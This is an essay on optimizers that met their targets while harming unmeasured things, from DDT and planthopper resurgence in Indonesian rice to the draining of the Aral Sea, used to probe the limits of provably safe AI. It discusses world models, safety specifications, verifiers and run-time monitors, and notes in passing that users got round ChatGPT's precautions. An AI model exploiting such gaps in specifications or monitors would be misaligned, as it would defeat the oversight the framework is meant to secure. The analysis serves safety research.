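# Optimizers that met their targets and harmed what they did not measure: the record from insecticides to ranking algorithms

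## What a target leaves out, and why it matters for proofs of AI safety

Optimization means choosing, from the available actions, the one that does best on a stated measure. People do it with budgets, spraying schedules and drug doses, and software does it many millions of times a day when it picks the next post or advertisement a person sees. It often works, but in a number of well-documented cases the measure improved as planned while the same actions seriously damaged something the measure did not cover, such as a river or a patient's heart. Economists call such damage a negative externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision. Sociologists speak of unintended consequences, and Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* credits the American sociologist Robert Merton with the first full analysis of them, in 1936.

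Some AI researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. Such a proof starts from a description of the world and doesn't cover anything the description omits. The record of older optimizers gives some idea of what people tend to leave out.

### Three ways to leave a variable out

An *optimizer* is any person, institution or algorithm that repeatedly picks actions to raise or lower a stated measure, called its *target*. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what people want. An *omitted variable* is something people care about that the optimizer's actions affected but that was missing from its target, its model of the world, or both.

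Suppose a delivery firm sets its route-planning software to minimise the minutes its vans spend per parcel. The software predicts how long any route would take, using a model that consists of a map, traffic data and an estimate of the time each stop takes. Within six months the average falls from four minutes to three, but over the same period more drivers strain their backs, vans go faster past a primary school, and more customers come home to a wet box on the step.

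The strain on drivers' backs is *unmodelled*. Neither the firm nor its software has a variable for strain, so no route is scored worse for causing it. The speed past the school is *untargeted*. The software uses speeds to calculate journey times, but the target has no term for danger to children, so the faster road counts as better. The wet boxes come from a *poor proxy*. The firm wants parcels to arrive in good condition, but it counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans it, and a driver saves time by scanning the box and leaving it in the rain.

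Let *x* be a route plan, *f(x)* the minutes per parcel and *h(x)* some harm. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) repairs a problem of this kind by adding the harm to the quantity the optimizer minimises, which becomes *f(x) + γh(x)*, where *γ* sets how much the harm counts. (It also subtracts a term for unexpected benefits.) For the backs, nobody has a measure *h*. For the speed, *h* is available but *γ* is zero. For the boxes, *γ* is positive, but the firm has replaced *h* with another function that agrees with it only until drivers have a reason to make the two differ.

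Only the unmodelled variable is a case of ignorance, which research can fix by finding out about backs. Research won't help the school, because the firm already has the speeds and gave them no weight. Someone has to decide to give them weight, and whoever profits from fast vans may resist that. The problem with the boxes requires better measurement, which usually costs money. A more capable optimizer with a richer model of the world would help with the backs at most.

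Nokhiz and colleagues sort their examples by cause, using three of Merton's categories: ignorance, error and a preoccupation with immediate interests. In their example of ignorance, a company staggers visits to the water cooler and loses the useful talk that happened there. In their example of error, a hiring tool scores candidates using weights based on a mistaken view of past hiring data. In their example of immediate interests, a firm discounts heavily to lift quarterly sales and teaches customers to wait for the next discount. These causes correspond loosely to unmodelled, poor proxy and untargeted. The match is only loose because a manager could easily have known that people talk at the water cooler, and Nokhiz and colleagues allow that one scenario can fall under different causes depending on who interprets it. It is easier to check where a variable sits in a model or a formula than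 what the designers knew or wanted. A variable's category can also change, as when the delivery firm receives its first injury claims but still adds no term for them, and workers' backs go from unmodelled to untargeted.

### Proofs relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of approaches for giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety. They criticize present practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Their example is ChatGPT, whose developer evaluated it for months before users got round its precautions within a day of release.

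Their framework has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. The *safety specification* states formally, in terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a world model. The *verifier* computes or bounds that number and backs the result with a proof or a weaker but still quantitative assurance. The guarantee holds if the number falls within a range that society has agreed to accept.

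If the delivery firm bought self-driving vans, the world model might describe brakes, roads and pedestrians, and the specification might cap the chance of hitting anyone at one in ten million per route. The verifier would then have to show that the driving software stays under that cap.

Dalrymple and colleagues add the condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of overstating them. The specification therefore determines which effects the model must include. If it concerns collisions, the modellers have to account for brakes and pedestrians, but not for back injuries among the staff who load the vans. The resulting proof can be correct and still leave those injuries out.

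All three kinds of omission can therefore remain after a valid proof. An unmodelled variable is missing from the world model. An untargeted one is in the world model but not in the specification. A poor proxy is in the specification, but its definition misses what people meant. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, from Computer Things, gives a small real example of a poor proxy. Programmers have proved correct many versions of "leftpad", a routine that adds characters in front of a text until it reaches a given width. Some of them add too little padding before a Hebrew letter that carries several marks. The proofs are valid, but the specification measures width in encoding units, and computer text encodes that one visible character as several units.

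Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that a proxy for harm may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The formal work they cite includes a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on objectives that omit part of what people value.

They also note that engineers have written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where the surroundings are known or controllable. But they caution that it may be impossible to make sufficiently accurate models wholly by hand for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Most of the historical cases come from those settings: cotton fields, fisheries, stock markets, hospital patients and people reading a news feed. Even so, one of their more ambitious examples is an AI that designs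 climate interventions, with a proof that these stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems.

For such settings they look to models that AI systems write or learn from data, preferably with human experts to audit them. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows on a small scale how this can go wrong. He had a language model write a board game as a program from a text of the rules and sample games of random play. A planner then used the program to search for good moves. The text left out one rule, which breaks ties by remaining pieces when a game reaches its move limit. That rule decides 2.5% of random games and about half of competent ones. A program without it could match every move in the sample and agree with the true game on at least 98% of the positions the planner visited. An agent with the same gap still lost 1.6 games for every one it won against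 an opponent with the full rules. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 40.4% over 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% in a fair match.

If a share *r* of random games triggers such a rule, a check of *N* random games misses it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. When *r* is 2.5%, a check of 20 games misses the rule about 60% of the time and a check of 100 games about 8%. Extra example games did not lead the language model to infer the rule. Completing the written rules worked better, but that requires someone who knows the rule exists. Aguilar Martín built the game to have this weakness, and his program had passed a test, which is much weaker evidence than a proof. Still, the result fits what *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes more broadly, that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer a world model's safety.

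### The critics, and the case for sound models

Smith (1985) raised the basic objection before the framework existed. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, he argued that a proof of correctness would not have stopped an American warning system from mistaking the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960. In Peter Ladkin's summary, Smith reasoned that engineers first model their problem and then write a program in terms of that model, and that verification does not check how the model relates to the world. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, meaning what people asked the software to do.

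People who work on verification can accept that theorems about the real world are theorems about mathematical models of it, and that a model that fits today may fail tomorrow, as Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, applies the objection directly to guaranteed-safe AI. He maintains a widely used library for testing programs and likes formal methods, but he thinks the framework has only moved the problem, because its users must now convince everyone else that the world model matches the world. Some parts of the world are unknown to everyone. He objects to a proposal that DNA-synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, because biologists cannot yet account for much of the RNA in the human body. He would rather people list the threats directly. But a list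 has the same gap, since it includes only the threats people thought of. Other critics add that even a correct model needs data on its starting conditions, and nobody can collect all of that data for a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues grant part of this in a footnote, where they say that a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

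Defenders reply that a model can be *sound* without being exact. A model is sound if it allows for everything that can really happen. The model for the self-driving van can allow a child on the pavement to step out at any moment and at any speed up to a sprint, without predicting what the child will do. The verifier then has to show that the van stops in time in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat human behaviour this way, as a set of possibilities with no claim about which will occur. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on tools for such proofs, Ammann wants the modelling language itself to express this kind of uncertainty, where nobody can state the odds. Such proofs require the van to be cautious, and if the modellers allow too wide a range of possibilities, no van that moves will pass.

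Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, because an auditor can search a written model for gaps, which is hard to do with a ministry's unwritten idea of how a river behaves.

Soundness, however, works by widening the range of a quantity already in the model, so it can't bound back strain unless someone has thought to include it. Estimates of a model's own error have the same limit. By a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a guarantee proved in the model holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, that is about 37%. But someone has to supply *ε*, and the formula covers only the guarantee as written. If the specification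 omits back strain, the guarantee doesn't cover it even when *ε* is zero.

Both Ammann and Dalrymple et al. recommend run-time monitoring, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and can trigger a switch to a backup system. If the model leaves out drivers' backs, the monitor has no prediction about them to check. It may still detect the harm indirectly, because drivers in pain slow down and minutes per parcel drift from the forecast, but by the time someone investigates, the drivers' backs are already injured. If an omitted variable never affected anything in the model, the monitor would give no warning.

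Progress on the framework's three parts has been uneven. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that success rates in automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. Her programme now begins with cybersecurity. ARIA, which funds the programme, says on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that it dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems because AI had advanced faster than expected. The change is therefore not evidence that models of such systems had failed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, added in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that feedback comes much faster in information technology. For ecology, epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann expects that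 people may have to verify a model's consistency instead of its correctness. Checking consistency would not necessarily reveal a missing variable, because a model can be consistent without it.

### Which cases count

The historical cases include only optimizers that met their targets, at least for a time, because these can show what a target leaves out. A spray that kills no insects is excluded, since anyone who watches the target will notice that failure. Because all the cases involved some harm, they cannot be used to estimate how often optimization causes it.

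Each case has to answer five questions. For the delivery firm the answers might run as follows.

1. What was the target? Minutes per parcel.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? Yes, with a fall from four minutes to three.
3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? Back injuries (unmodelled), speed past the school (untargeted) and the state of the parcels (poor proxy).
4. How did the harm come to light? An insurer noticed the injury claims, and nobody at the firm had been looking.
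5. How large was it? Only injuries beyond the *counterfactual* count, meaning beyond what would have happened without the new routes. If those cost £30,000 a year and the saved time is worth £100,000, the *harm-to-gain ratio* for injuries is 0.3.

Real cases seldom answer the fifth question so neatly, and for some the counterfactual is a matter of dispute.

None of these optimizers was proved safe against a formal specification, and many had no mathematical world model, though some fishery managers and traders used one. The cases therefore cannot show that a guaranteed-safe AI would fail, but they are relevant to an earlier step, when people decide what to model and what to specify. The builders of a guaranteed-safe system have to take that step too. They have better tools than a 1950s ministry had, but their optimizer may search far harder through whatever the specification permits.

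## Insecticide campaigns and returning pests, 1940s to today

Synthetic insecticides, the earliest case, were a large success at first. During the Second World War, a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Orlando, Florida, screened more than 10,000 compounds for use against lice, mosquitoes and other pests that plagued soldiers. The laboratory's director, Edward Knipling, recalled that the team "cut corners" to reach a recommendation quickly, as quoted in Patterson's history of mosquito control, *Looking Backward, Looking Forward* (2016). The laboratory looked for compounds that killed insects and kept killing them, and DDT did so for months after a single application. In the winter of 1943–44, health workers dusted more than two and a half million people in southern Italy with DDT and stopped a typhus epidemic in Naples.

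After the war, health services sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses, where malaria mosquitoes rest. Sri Lanka had about two million malaria cases in 1948 and 17 in 1963, according to *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*. In India, annual cases fell from 75 million to a few thousand within a few years, according to *Global Fight against Malaria*. These campaigns counted malaria cases, which is close to what people cared about. *DDT and Malaria Prevention* (Bouwman, van den Berg and Kylin, 2011) reports that when South Africa later replaced DDT with other chemicals, cases and deaths rose suddenly, and that they fell again after the country brought DDT back along with other measures.

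Farming measured success by the harvest. Indonesia raised its average rice yield from two to four and a half tonnes per hectare during the 1970s and 1980s, using new varieties, fertilizer, irrigation and insecticide. The insecticide's contribution is doubtful. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) cites research in which extra fertilizer clearly raised yields and extra insecticide did not.

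### How spraying can raise the pest it kills

Entomologists call it *resurgence* when sprayed fields have significantly more of a pest, or more damage from it, than unsprayed ones. The best-studied example is the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect about three millimetres long. It was such a minor pest before the 1970s that the two main textbooks on Asian rice pests did not print a picture of it. In large numbers it turns whole fields brown and kills them, damage that growers call hopperburn.

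A female planthopper lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a rice crop lasts about three planthopper generations. If she lays 300, the population stays level when two survive to breed. If six survive, it triples with each generation and is 27 times as large after three. A spray can therefore kill most of the planthoppers in a field and still leave more of them at harvest, if a few more of each surviving female's offspring live to breed.

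**Loss of natural enemies.** In an unsprayed rice paddy, insects that feed on plankton and rotting plants appear early in the season. Spiders, water striders and beetles eat them, so these predators are already numerous when the pests arrive. A small bug, *Cyrtorhinus lividipennis*, eats the eggs of one pest, the planthopper. Spraying kills adult planthoppers and predators but does not reach the planthopper eggs, which are laid inside the leaf sheaths. The eggs then hatch into a field with fewer predators.

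Spraying selects for resistance because the insects that survive are those that tolerate the insecticide best, and they pass the trait on. Malaria mosquitoes resistant to DDT first appeared in Greece in 1951, according to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*. Imidacloprid is a widely used modern insecticide, and the dose needed to kill half of a sample of planthoppers in Japan rose about 375-fold between 2005 and 2017, based on figures in Putri and Yamamuro (2026), *Pathways to sustainable rice insect pest management*. Spraying can also help planthoppers overcome rice varieties bred to resist them. A few planthoppers can feed on these varieties anyway, and their descendants multiply quickly when spraying has killed their predators.

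**Weak doses of some insecticides stimulate reproduction.** Planthoppers feed near the water at the base of the rice plant, where the dose that reaches them is often too small to kill them. In *Factors Affecting Insecticide-Induced Resurgence of the Brown Planthopper, Nilaparvata lugens on Rice*, Chelliah and Heinrichs (1980) put planthoppers on sprayed potted rice once the residues were too weak to kill them. Insects on plants sprayed with deltamethrin fed 61% more than those on unsprayed plants, matured about a day sooner, and produced 321 young compared with 166. Methyl parathion and diazinon also increased feeding and reproduction. A fourth insecticide, Perthane, reduced both.

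A pest can return without resurgence in this sense, as malaria did in Sri Lanka. By 1963 the disease had almost disappeared, and the health service stopped spraying, partly out of overconfidence and partly to prevent resistance, according to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*. An epidemic followed, with 537,700 registered cases in 1969. The spraying had not caused the epidemic, but when spraying resumed, resistance was so widespread that DDT no longer controlled the mosquitoes.

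### The planthopper experiments

Heinrichs, Aquino and colleagues tested resurgence in rice paddies at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines (*Resurgence of Nilaparvata lugens (Stål) Populations as Influenced by Method and Timing*, 1982). They divided the paddies into plots of 30 to 45 square metres, randomly assigned each treatment to four plots, and left some plots unsprayed. They then counted planthoppers per hill (a clump of three or four rice seedlings). Control becomes worthwhile at about 20 planthoppers per hill. The table gives their results for carbofuran and those of a trial of different doses from a later review, *Factors Contributing to Brown Planthopper Resurgence*, by Chelliah and Heinrichs.

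| Treatment | Planthoppers per hill | Unsprayed plots | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbofuran, first test: four leaf sprays | 749 | 120 | yes |
| Carbofuran, first test: four doses of granules in the water | 44 | 120 | no |
| Carbofuran, first test: one dose at the roots | 87 | 120 | no |
| Carbofuran, second test: three leaf sprays | 2,456 | 123 | yes |
| Carbofuran, second test: three doses of granules in the water | 541 | 123 | yes |
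| Carbofuran, second test: three doses at the roots | 1,196 | 123 | yes |
| Deltamethrin, three leaf sprays at 10 g per hectare | 210 | 60 | no |
| Deltamethrin, three leaf sprays at 20 g per hectare | 220 | 60 | yes |
| Deltamethrin, three leaf sprays at 30 g per hectare | 850 | 60 | yes |
| Methyl parathion, three leaf sprays at 250 g per hectare | 112 | 60 | no |
| Methyl parathion, three leaf sprays at 500 g per hectare | 145 | 60 | no |
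| Methyl parathion, three leaf sprays at 750 g per hectare | 360 | 60 | yes |

In the first carbofuran test, the leaf sprays left 97% of the hills hopperburned, compared with 8% in the unsprayed plots. In the second, planthopper numbers collapsed in all the plots around day 80, for reasons nobody could explain, and damage was about equal. If weak doses stimulate planthoppers, heavier doses may have produced more of them because a heavy dose on the leaves is still a weak one at the base of the plant.

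A single spray of deltamethrin made no difference on any date, but every schedule that included sprays 50 and 65 days after transplanting caused an outbreak. Plots sprayed four times held 1,900 young planthoppers per hill. They had 34 times as many eggs as the unsprayed plots but only five times as many adults, or about seven times as many eggs per adult. Heinrichs and colleagues concluded that the main cause was stimulated reproduction in the planthoppers and that the loss of natural enemies was a minor one. The egg-eating bug was most common where planthoppers were most numerous, and the sprays did not reduce the share of eggs that parasitic wasps attacked. Spiders did disappear from the plots with late sprays, but even unsprayed plots had fewer than one per hill.

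In the discussion printed with the review, a scientist named Perfect objected that predators can quickly walk or fly back into a small plot from the one next door. He added that the number of predators per planthopper matters more than their total number. Both points seem right, and a national spraying campaign leaves far fewer unsprayed fields nearby from which predators can return. The loss of predators may also contribute to the increase in planthoppers, because deltamethrin only about doubled the number of young in the greenhouse. The plots show convincingly that some insecticides multiply planthoppers, but they probably understate how much the loss of predators contributes when a whole district sprays.

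The effect depends on conditions. Another participant said that researchers in several countries had failed to produce it, and Chelliah replied that the effect requires a field that already has some planthoppers. At the Philippine institute, it was dependable enough that plant breeders sprayed these insecticides to raise planthoppers for testing new varieties.

### Indonesia sprays, stops and sprays again

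Indonesia's rice programme, called BIMAS or "mass guidance", aimed in the 1960s to make the country self-sufficient. Farmers who bought seed on credit also had to take the prescribed fertilizer and pesticide, and were supposed to spray on a fixed schedule whether or not they saw pests. In some areas, village officials cut down the crops of farmers who did not plant the latest varieties. Government spending on pesticide subsidies rose from $50 million a year in the 1970s to more than $150 million a year in the mid-1980s.

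Serious planthopper outbreaks began in the 1974–75 season. Breeders introduced resistant rice varieties, which worked for a season or two until a new strain of planthopper appeared in 1977. They then introduced more varieties, which worked for several years. Indonesia, once the world's largest rice importer, reached self-sufficiency in 1984, and the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gave President Suharto a gold medal for it in November 1985. Over two seasons in 1985 and 1986, planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice.

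Most of this damage never appeared in the ministry's statistics. Local pest observers sent their estimates to district and then provincial officials, and officials at each level reduced them to avoid embarrassing their superiors. According to a story that Thorburn says is popular among supporters of the later reforms, the truth came out only because farmers from Suharto's home village appealed to his brother. The planning agency investigated, and scientists took matchboxes of insects and spiders into the president's office to explain what the sprays were killing.

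Suharto's decree of 1986 banned 57 insecticide products for rice, still allowed ten that act on a narrower range of insects, and began to phase out the subsidies. It also made *integrated pest management* national policy. Under this approach, farmers rely on natural enemies and resistant varieties and spray only when a pest threatens real damage. The first attempt to teach it failed. The extension service spent $4.19 million in seven months but reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it had planned to train, and fewer than a quarter of those it reached entered a rice field during the course.

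From 1989 a new programme ran "farmer field schools" instead, with technical help from the FAO. In each school, about 25 farmers met weekly for a season and compared a plot sprayed on the official schedule with one they managed themselves. They counted insects, drew what they found and put netting over rice plants to see which creatures ate which. Participants cut their spraying from 2.8 times a season to less than once and had slightly higher yields. Over a million farmers had attended by 1999. Nationally, pesticide applications halved after the subsidies ended, while rice output grew by three million tons in four years, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Removal of pesticide subsidies*.

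The programme ended in 1999, a year after Suharto resigned. In the early 2000s the government deregulated pesticide imports and sales. The agriculture minister later defended this by saying that the field schools had already taught farmers to spray sensibly, though only about 2% of the country's rice farmers and farm workers had attended one. Between 2000 and 2012 annual pesticide imports grew from $50 million to almost $300 million. Companies offered shopkeepers bonuses and gave farmers T-shirts, lottery tickets for refrigerators and even trips to Mecca. Officials recorded planthoppers on 24,152 hectares of Java's rice in 2008 and on 223,656 hectares in 2011.

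### The two reversals as a rough test

Rice farmers on Java sprayed heavily before 1986, less until about 2002, and heavily again afterwards. Severe outbreaks came in the two periods of heavy spraying. *The Tsunami of Pesticide Use for Rice Production on Java* (Prihandiani, Bella and colleagues, 2021) attributes the planthopper's return to the destruction of its predators. But other conditions also changed when spraying fell and when it rose again, and these may have affected the outbreaks too.

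The most serious rival explanation is the choice of rice variety. The 1986 decree also enforced the planting of resistant varieties, which may have contributed to the calm that followed. From 2004 the government handed out hybrid seed that planthoppers attack readily. In 2011 it dropped the hybrids and distributed resistant varieties, and the infested area fell by 87% in a year. Pesticide imports in 2012 were still nearly six times their value in 2000, so a drop in spraying is unlikely to explain that fall. The effect of spraying also depends on the variety. In field trials that Chelliah and Heinrichs review, spraying multiplied planthoppers 74-fold on a susceptible variety and 5-fold on a resistant one.

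Weather explains part of the timing, since 2010 and 2011 were very wet and 2012 was dry. It doesn't explain well why outbreaks stayed limited for some twenty years, though, since those must have included wet years too. Fertilizer makes rice lusher and more attractive to planthoppers, but Indonesia kept subsidising it until 1998, through most of those twenty years. An Indian experiment with very high nitrogen and close planting also produced only moderate increases in planthoppers and no hopperburn.

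*Fast-Breeding Insect Devastates Java's Rice* (Fox 2014) reports that fields sprayed more often had more hopperburn. Farmers also spray more when they see more planthoppers, so this correlation is weak evidence that spraying caused the damage. Fox puts Java's loss in 2011 at more than 1.96 million tons, or 8.8 tons per hectare of the officially infested area. An average Indonesian hectare yields a little over five tons, so either officials missed much of the infested area, as Thorburn suspects, or Fox's figure is too high.

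The two reversals and the randomized plots together make it likely that heavy spraying was a major cause of Indonesia's outbreaks. They do not show how much of the damage it caused, and the 2012 collapse suggests that crop varieties and weather can matter as much as spraying in a given year.

### Damage outside the field

DDT breaks down into DDE, which collects in body fat and becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain. In falcons, eagles and other birds of prey, DDE reduces the supply of calcium to the eggshell, and the parents crush the thinner shells when they sit on them. The British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe measured shells in old egg collections and reported in 1967 that they had abruptly become thinner in the late 1940s, when DDT came into use. Researchers later produced the same thinning by feeding DDE to captive ducks. The evidence for this harm is much stronger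 than the evidence for the popular story about cats parachuted into Borneo after DDT spraying, which has been exaggerated over time. The United States banned DDT in 1972.

People also absorb DDT, especially in sprayed houses. Bouwman and colleagues cite a review of 494 studies that found possible links with breast cancer, diabetes and impaired development in children, and other researchers have tried to estimate infant deaths from exposure. Few of the reviewed studies came from countries that spray houses against malaria. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the spraying has saved many lives but that nobody can call it safe.

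In a more recent study, published in *Science* in 2024, the economist Frank tried to measure harm to infants from today's insecticides. The study used a *natural experiment*, a change that researchers did not make but that affected some places and not others. Since 2006 a fungal disease has spread from county to county across North America, killing bats, which eat crop pests. Frank compared changes in insecticide use and infant deaths between counties the disease had reached and those it had not. After the disease arrived, farmers used 31% more insecticide and infant mortality rose by 7.9%, or 1,334 additional deaths. Crop revenue fell by nearly 29%, apparently because the chemicals were a poor substitute for bats.

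Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, dispute that insecticide caused the deaths. Several of them work on pesticide safety at Germany's federal risk-assessment institute. They point out that Frank never tested directly whether infant deaths rose with insecticide use. In most individual years, the estimated rise in mortality is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it becomes significant only when Frank groups the years in pairs. Between the fourth and fifth years after the disease arrived, insecticide use kept rising while the estimated effect on mortality shrank. The date of the bats' decline is also uncertain, because confirmation of the disease lagged by up to four years.

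Frank replied that any other cause would have had to follow the disease from county to county and year to year. He also argued that farmers use too many different chemicals for a simple comparison of dose and deaths. *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025) answers him point by point and repeats that county averages cannot reveal what happened to individual infants. That objection is weaker than the others because Frank estimated how many infants died in a county, not which ones. A harder problem is that losing bats might harm infants through poverty rather than insecticides. Frank's figures show that farm revenue fell by more than a quarter, and poverty raises infant mortality. His conclusions held when he controlled for employment, but the critics note that he did not account for mothers' incomes. The deaths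 justify testing mothers and infants for insecticides, as the critics suggest, but it has not been established that spraying caused them.

### Early warnings and the five questions

Entomologists had warned of much of this. In 1943 Joseph Ginsburg of Rutgers University received a sample of DDT and ran 32 field experiments in New Jersey. He found that doses strong enough to kill some mosquito larvae also poisoned at least three species of fish, and he asked for more trials before anyone recommended it. Published reports of insecticides causing pest outbreaks go back at least to 1951, when one described an outbreak on walnuts. In 1959 four entomologists at the University of California proposed "integrated control", which combines chemicals with natural enemies. Heinrichs and colleagues wrote in 1982, three years before Indonesia's worst outbreak, that countries had to manage pesticides better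 "to avoid catastrophe". They wanted every insecticide tested for whether it made pests resurge before farmers were told to use it.

For Indonesia's rice programme, the five questions have these answers.

1. What was the target? Enough home-grown rice to end imports.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? Yes, in 1984, though the insecticides may have contributed little.
3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? The predators and the planthopper's response to weak doses were unmodelled, since the spraying calendar had no place for either. By 2002 the government knew about the predators and opened the market anyway, so they had become untargeted. The official damage reports were a poor proxy for damage.
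4. How did the harm come to light? Farmers saw their fields turn brown, and they had to go around the ministry to be heard.
5. How large was it? The Convention on Biological Diversity puts pest damage to the rice sector by the mid-1980s at $1.5 billion, as much as ten years of pesticide subsidies at their mid-1980s level. It gives no period for that figure, and some of the damage would have occurred without spraying. A harm-to-gain ratio would also need the value of the rice that the insecticides saved, which nobody has measured well.

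## Irrigation for production targets, 1950s to today

Soviet planners wanted more cotton, and in the deserts of Central Asia they could grow more only by irrigating. They took the water from the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, two rivers that flow from the mountains in the southeast towards the Aral Sea. The sea is a salt lake with no outlet, on the border between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. In 1960 it was the fourth-largest lake in the world.

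In the 1950s the Soviet government decided to double the land under cotton, according to WMO, the UN's weather agency. Harvests grew until the Soviet Union was the second-largest cotton exporter, after China. *The Death of The Aral Sea*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes the project as a huge success in the planners' statistics. But Uzbek officials had inflated those statistics for years by reporting cotton that nobody grew, and the resulting scandal implicated the republic's whole political class. Central Asian cotton was also of low quality, according to *Sea changes* (Wheeler, 2016), a thesis based on fieldwork and Soviet archives.

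### How the sea lost its water

The geographer Micklin compiled the main figures in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988). Irrigated land in the basin grew from about 5 million hectares in 1960 to 7.6 million in 1987. The largest diversion, the Karakum Canal, runs 1,300 kilometres from the Amu Darya into the desert. Between 1956 and 1986 it diverted 225 cubic kilometres of water, about a fifth of the sea's 1960 volume, and none of that water reached the sea.

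From 1926 to 1960, the Aral Sea gained an average of 55.2 cubic kilometres of water a year from rivers and 8.2 from rain, and lost 64.1 to evaporation. Leaving aside a little groundwater, that was a net loss of 0.7 a year, so the level hardly moved. From 1970 to 1985, it gained 16.3 from rivers and 6.6 from rain and lost 56.2 to evaporation, a net loss of 33.3 a year. River inflow averaged 5.2 in the early 1980s and was reportedly near zero in 1986. Dry years contributed, but Micklin attributes most of the decline to irrigation.

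| Year | Level (metres) | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salt (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53.4 | 68,000 | 1,090 | 10 |
| 1976 | 48.3 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 |
| 1987 | 40.5 | 41,000 | 374 | 27 |

By the summer of 2014, the Aral Sea had shrunk to 10% of its area and 4% of its volume in 1960, and its eastern basin had dried out entirely, according to *The Aral Sea*.

Irrigated land in the Aral Sea basin grew from 3 to 5 million hectares between 1900 and 1960 without measurably reducing the flow of river water into the sea. A model fitted to those sixty years of data would have wrongly predicted that more irrigation would not harm the sea. Farmers' withdrawals had shrunk the spring floods, so less water evaporated from flooded land and delta lakes, and this roughly made up for what the crops used. In the 1960s this saving could grow no further, so additional withdrawals reduced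 the inflow.

### Fish, dust and health

The commercial catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to zero by the early 1980s, and 20 of the 24 native fish species disappeared. Wheeler judges that rising salinity harmed the fish more than the loss of water did. Soviet officials sent frozen ocean fish by rail to the port of Aralsk to keep its factories running. Of 173 animal species that had lived around the sea, mainly in the river deltas, 38 survived. Trappers in the Amu Darya delta took 650,000 muskrat skins in 1960 and 2,500 a year by the 1980s.

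Satellite images first showed large storms of salt and dust from the exposed seabed in 1975. Soviet scientists estimated that wind carried off 43 million tonnes of salt a year. *Can the Aral Sea be reborn?* (Wise, 2026) gives more than 100 million tons a year, but that figure includes fertilizers and pesticides. With less water to moderate the climate, summers grew hotter and winters colder. The growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by about ten days, and cotton plantations there had to switch to rice.

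Drinking water around the sea became saltier and more polluted. Micklin reports that this was thought to be the main cause of rising rates of intestinal illness, especially among children, and throat cancer. The claim about intestinal illness is credible, because dirty water is a well-understood cause of it. The cancer claim is weaker, since his sources for it include a magazine and a literary newspaper, and many things can change a cancer rate. Salt dust may well harm people's lungs, but researchers still disagree about how much of the region's illness comes from the drying of the sea. Some of the illness predates the drying. Wheeler found that in the late 1950s many remote fishing settlements already had to drink sea water, and doctors had not eradicated leprosy. Farm chemicals would also have polluted the rivers even if the sea had stayed full.

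### How irrigation salts the soil

Irrigation also damaged the cotton fields themselves. Unlined canals leak, and farmers often put more water on a field than the crop can use. In the early 1980s only about 60% of the water withdrawn in the Aral basin was used productively in the fields, the lowest share of any Soviet region. Where drainage is poor, the surplus collects underground and raises the water table, and the rising water dissolves salts in the soil. Once the water table is within a metre or two of the surface, the soil draws water upward like a wick. The water evaporates, and the salt left near the roots makes it harder for plants to take up water.

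Irrigation water itself contains salt. If a hectare receives 10,000 cubic metres in a year and each litre contains half a gram of salt, the field gains five tonnes unless something carries the salt away.

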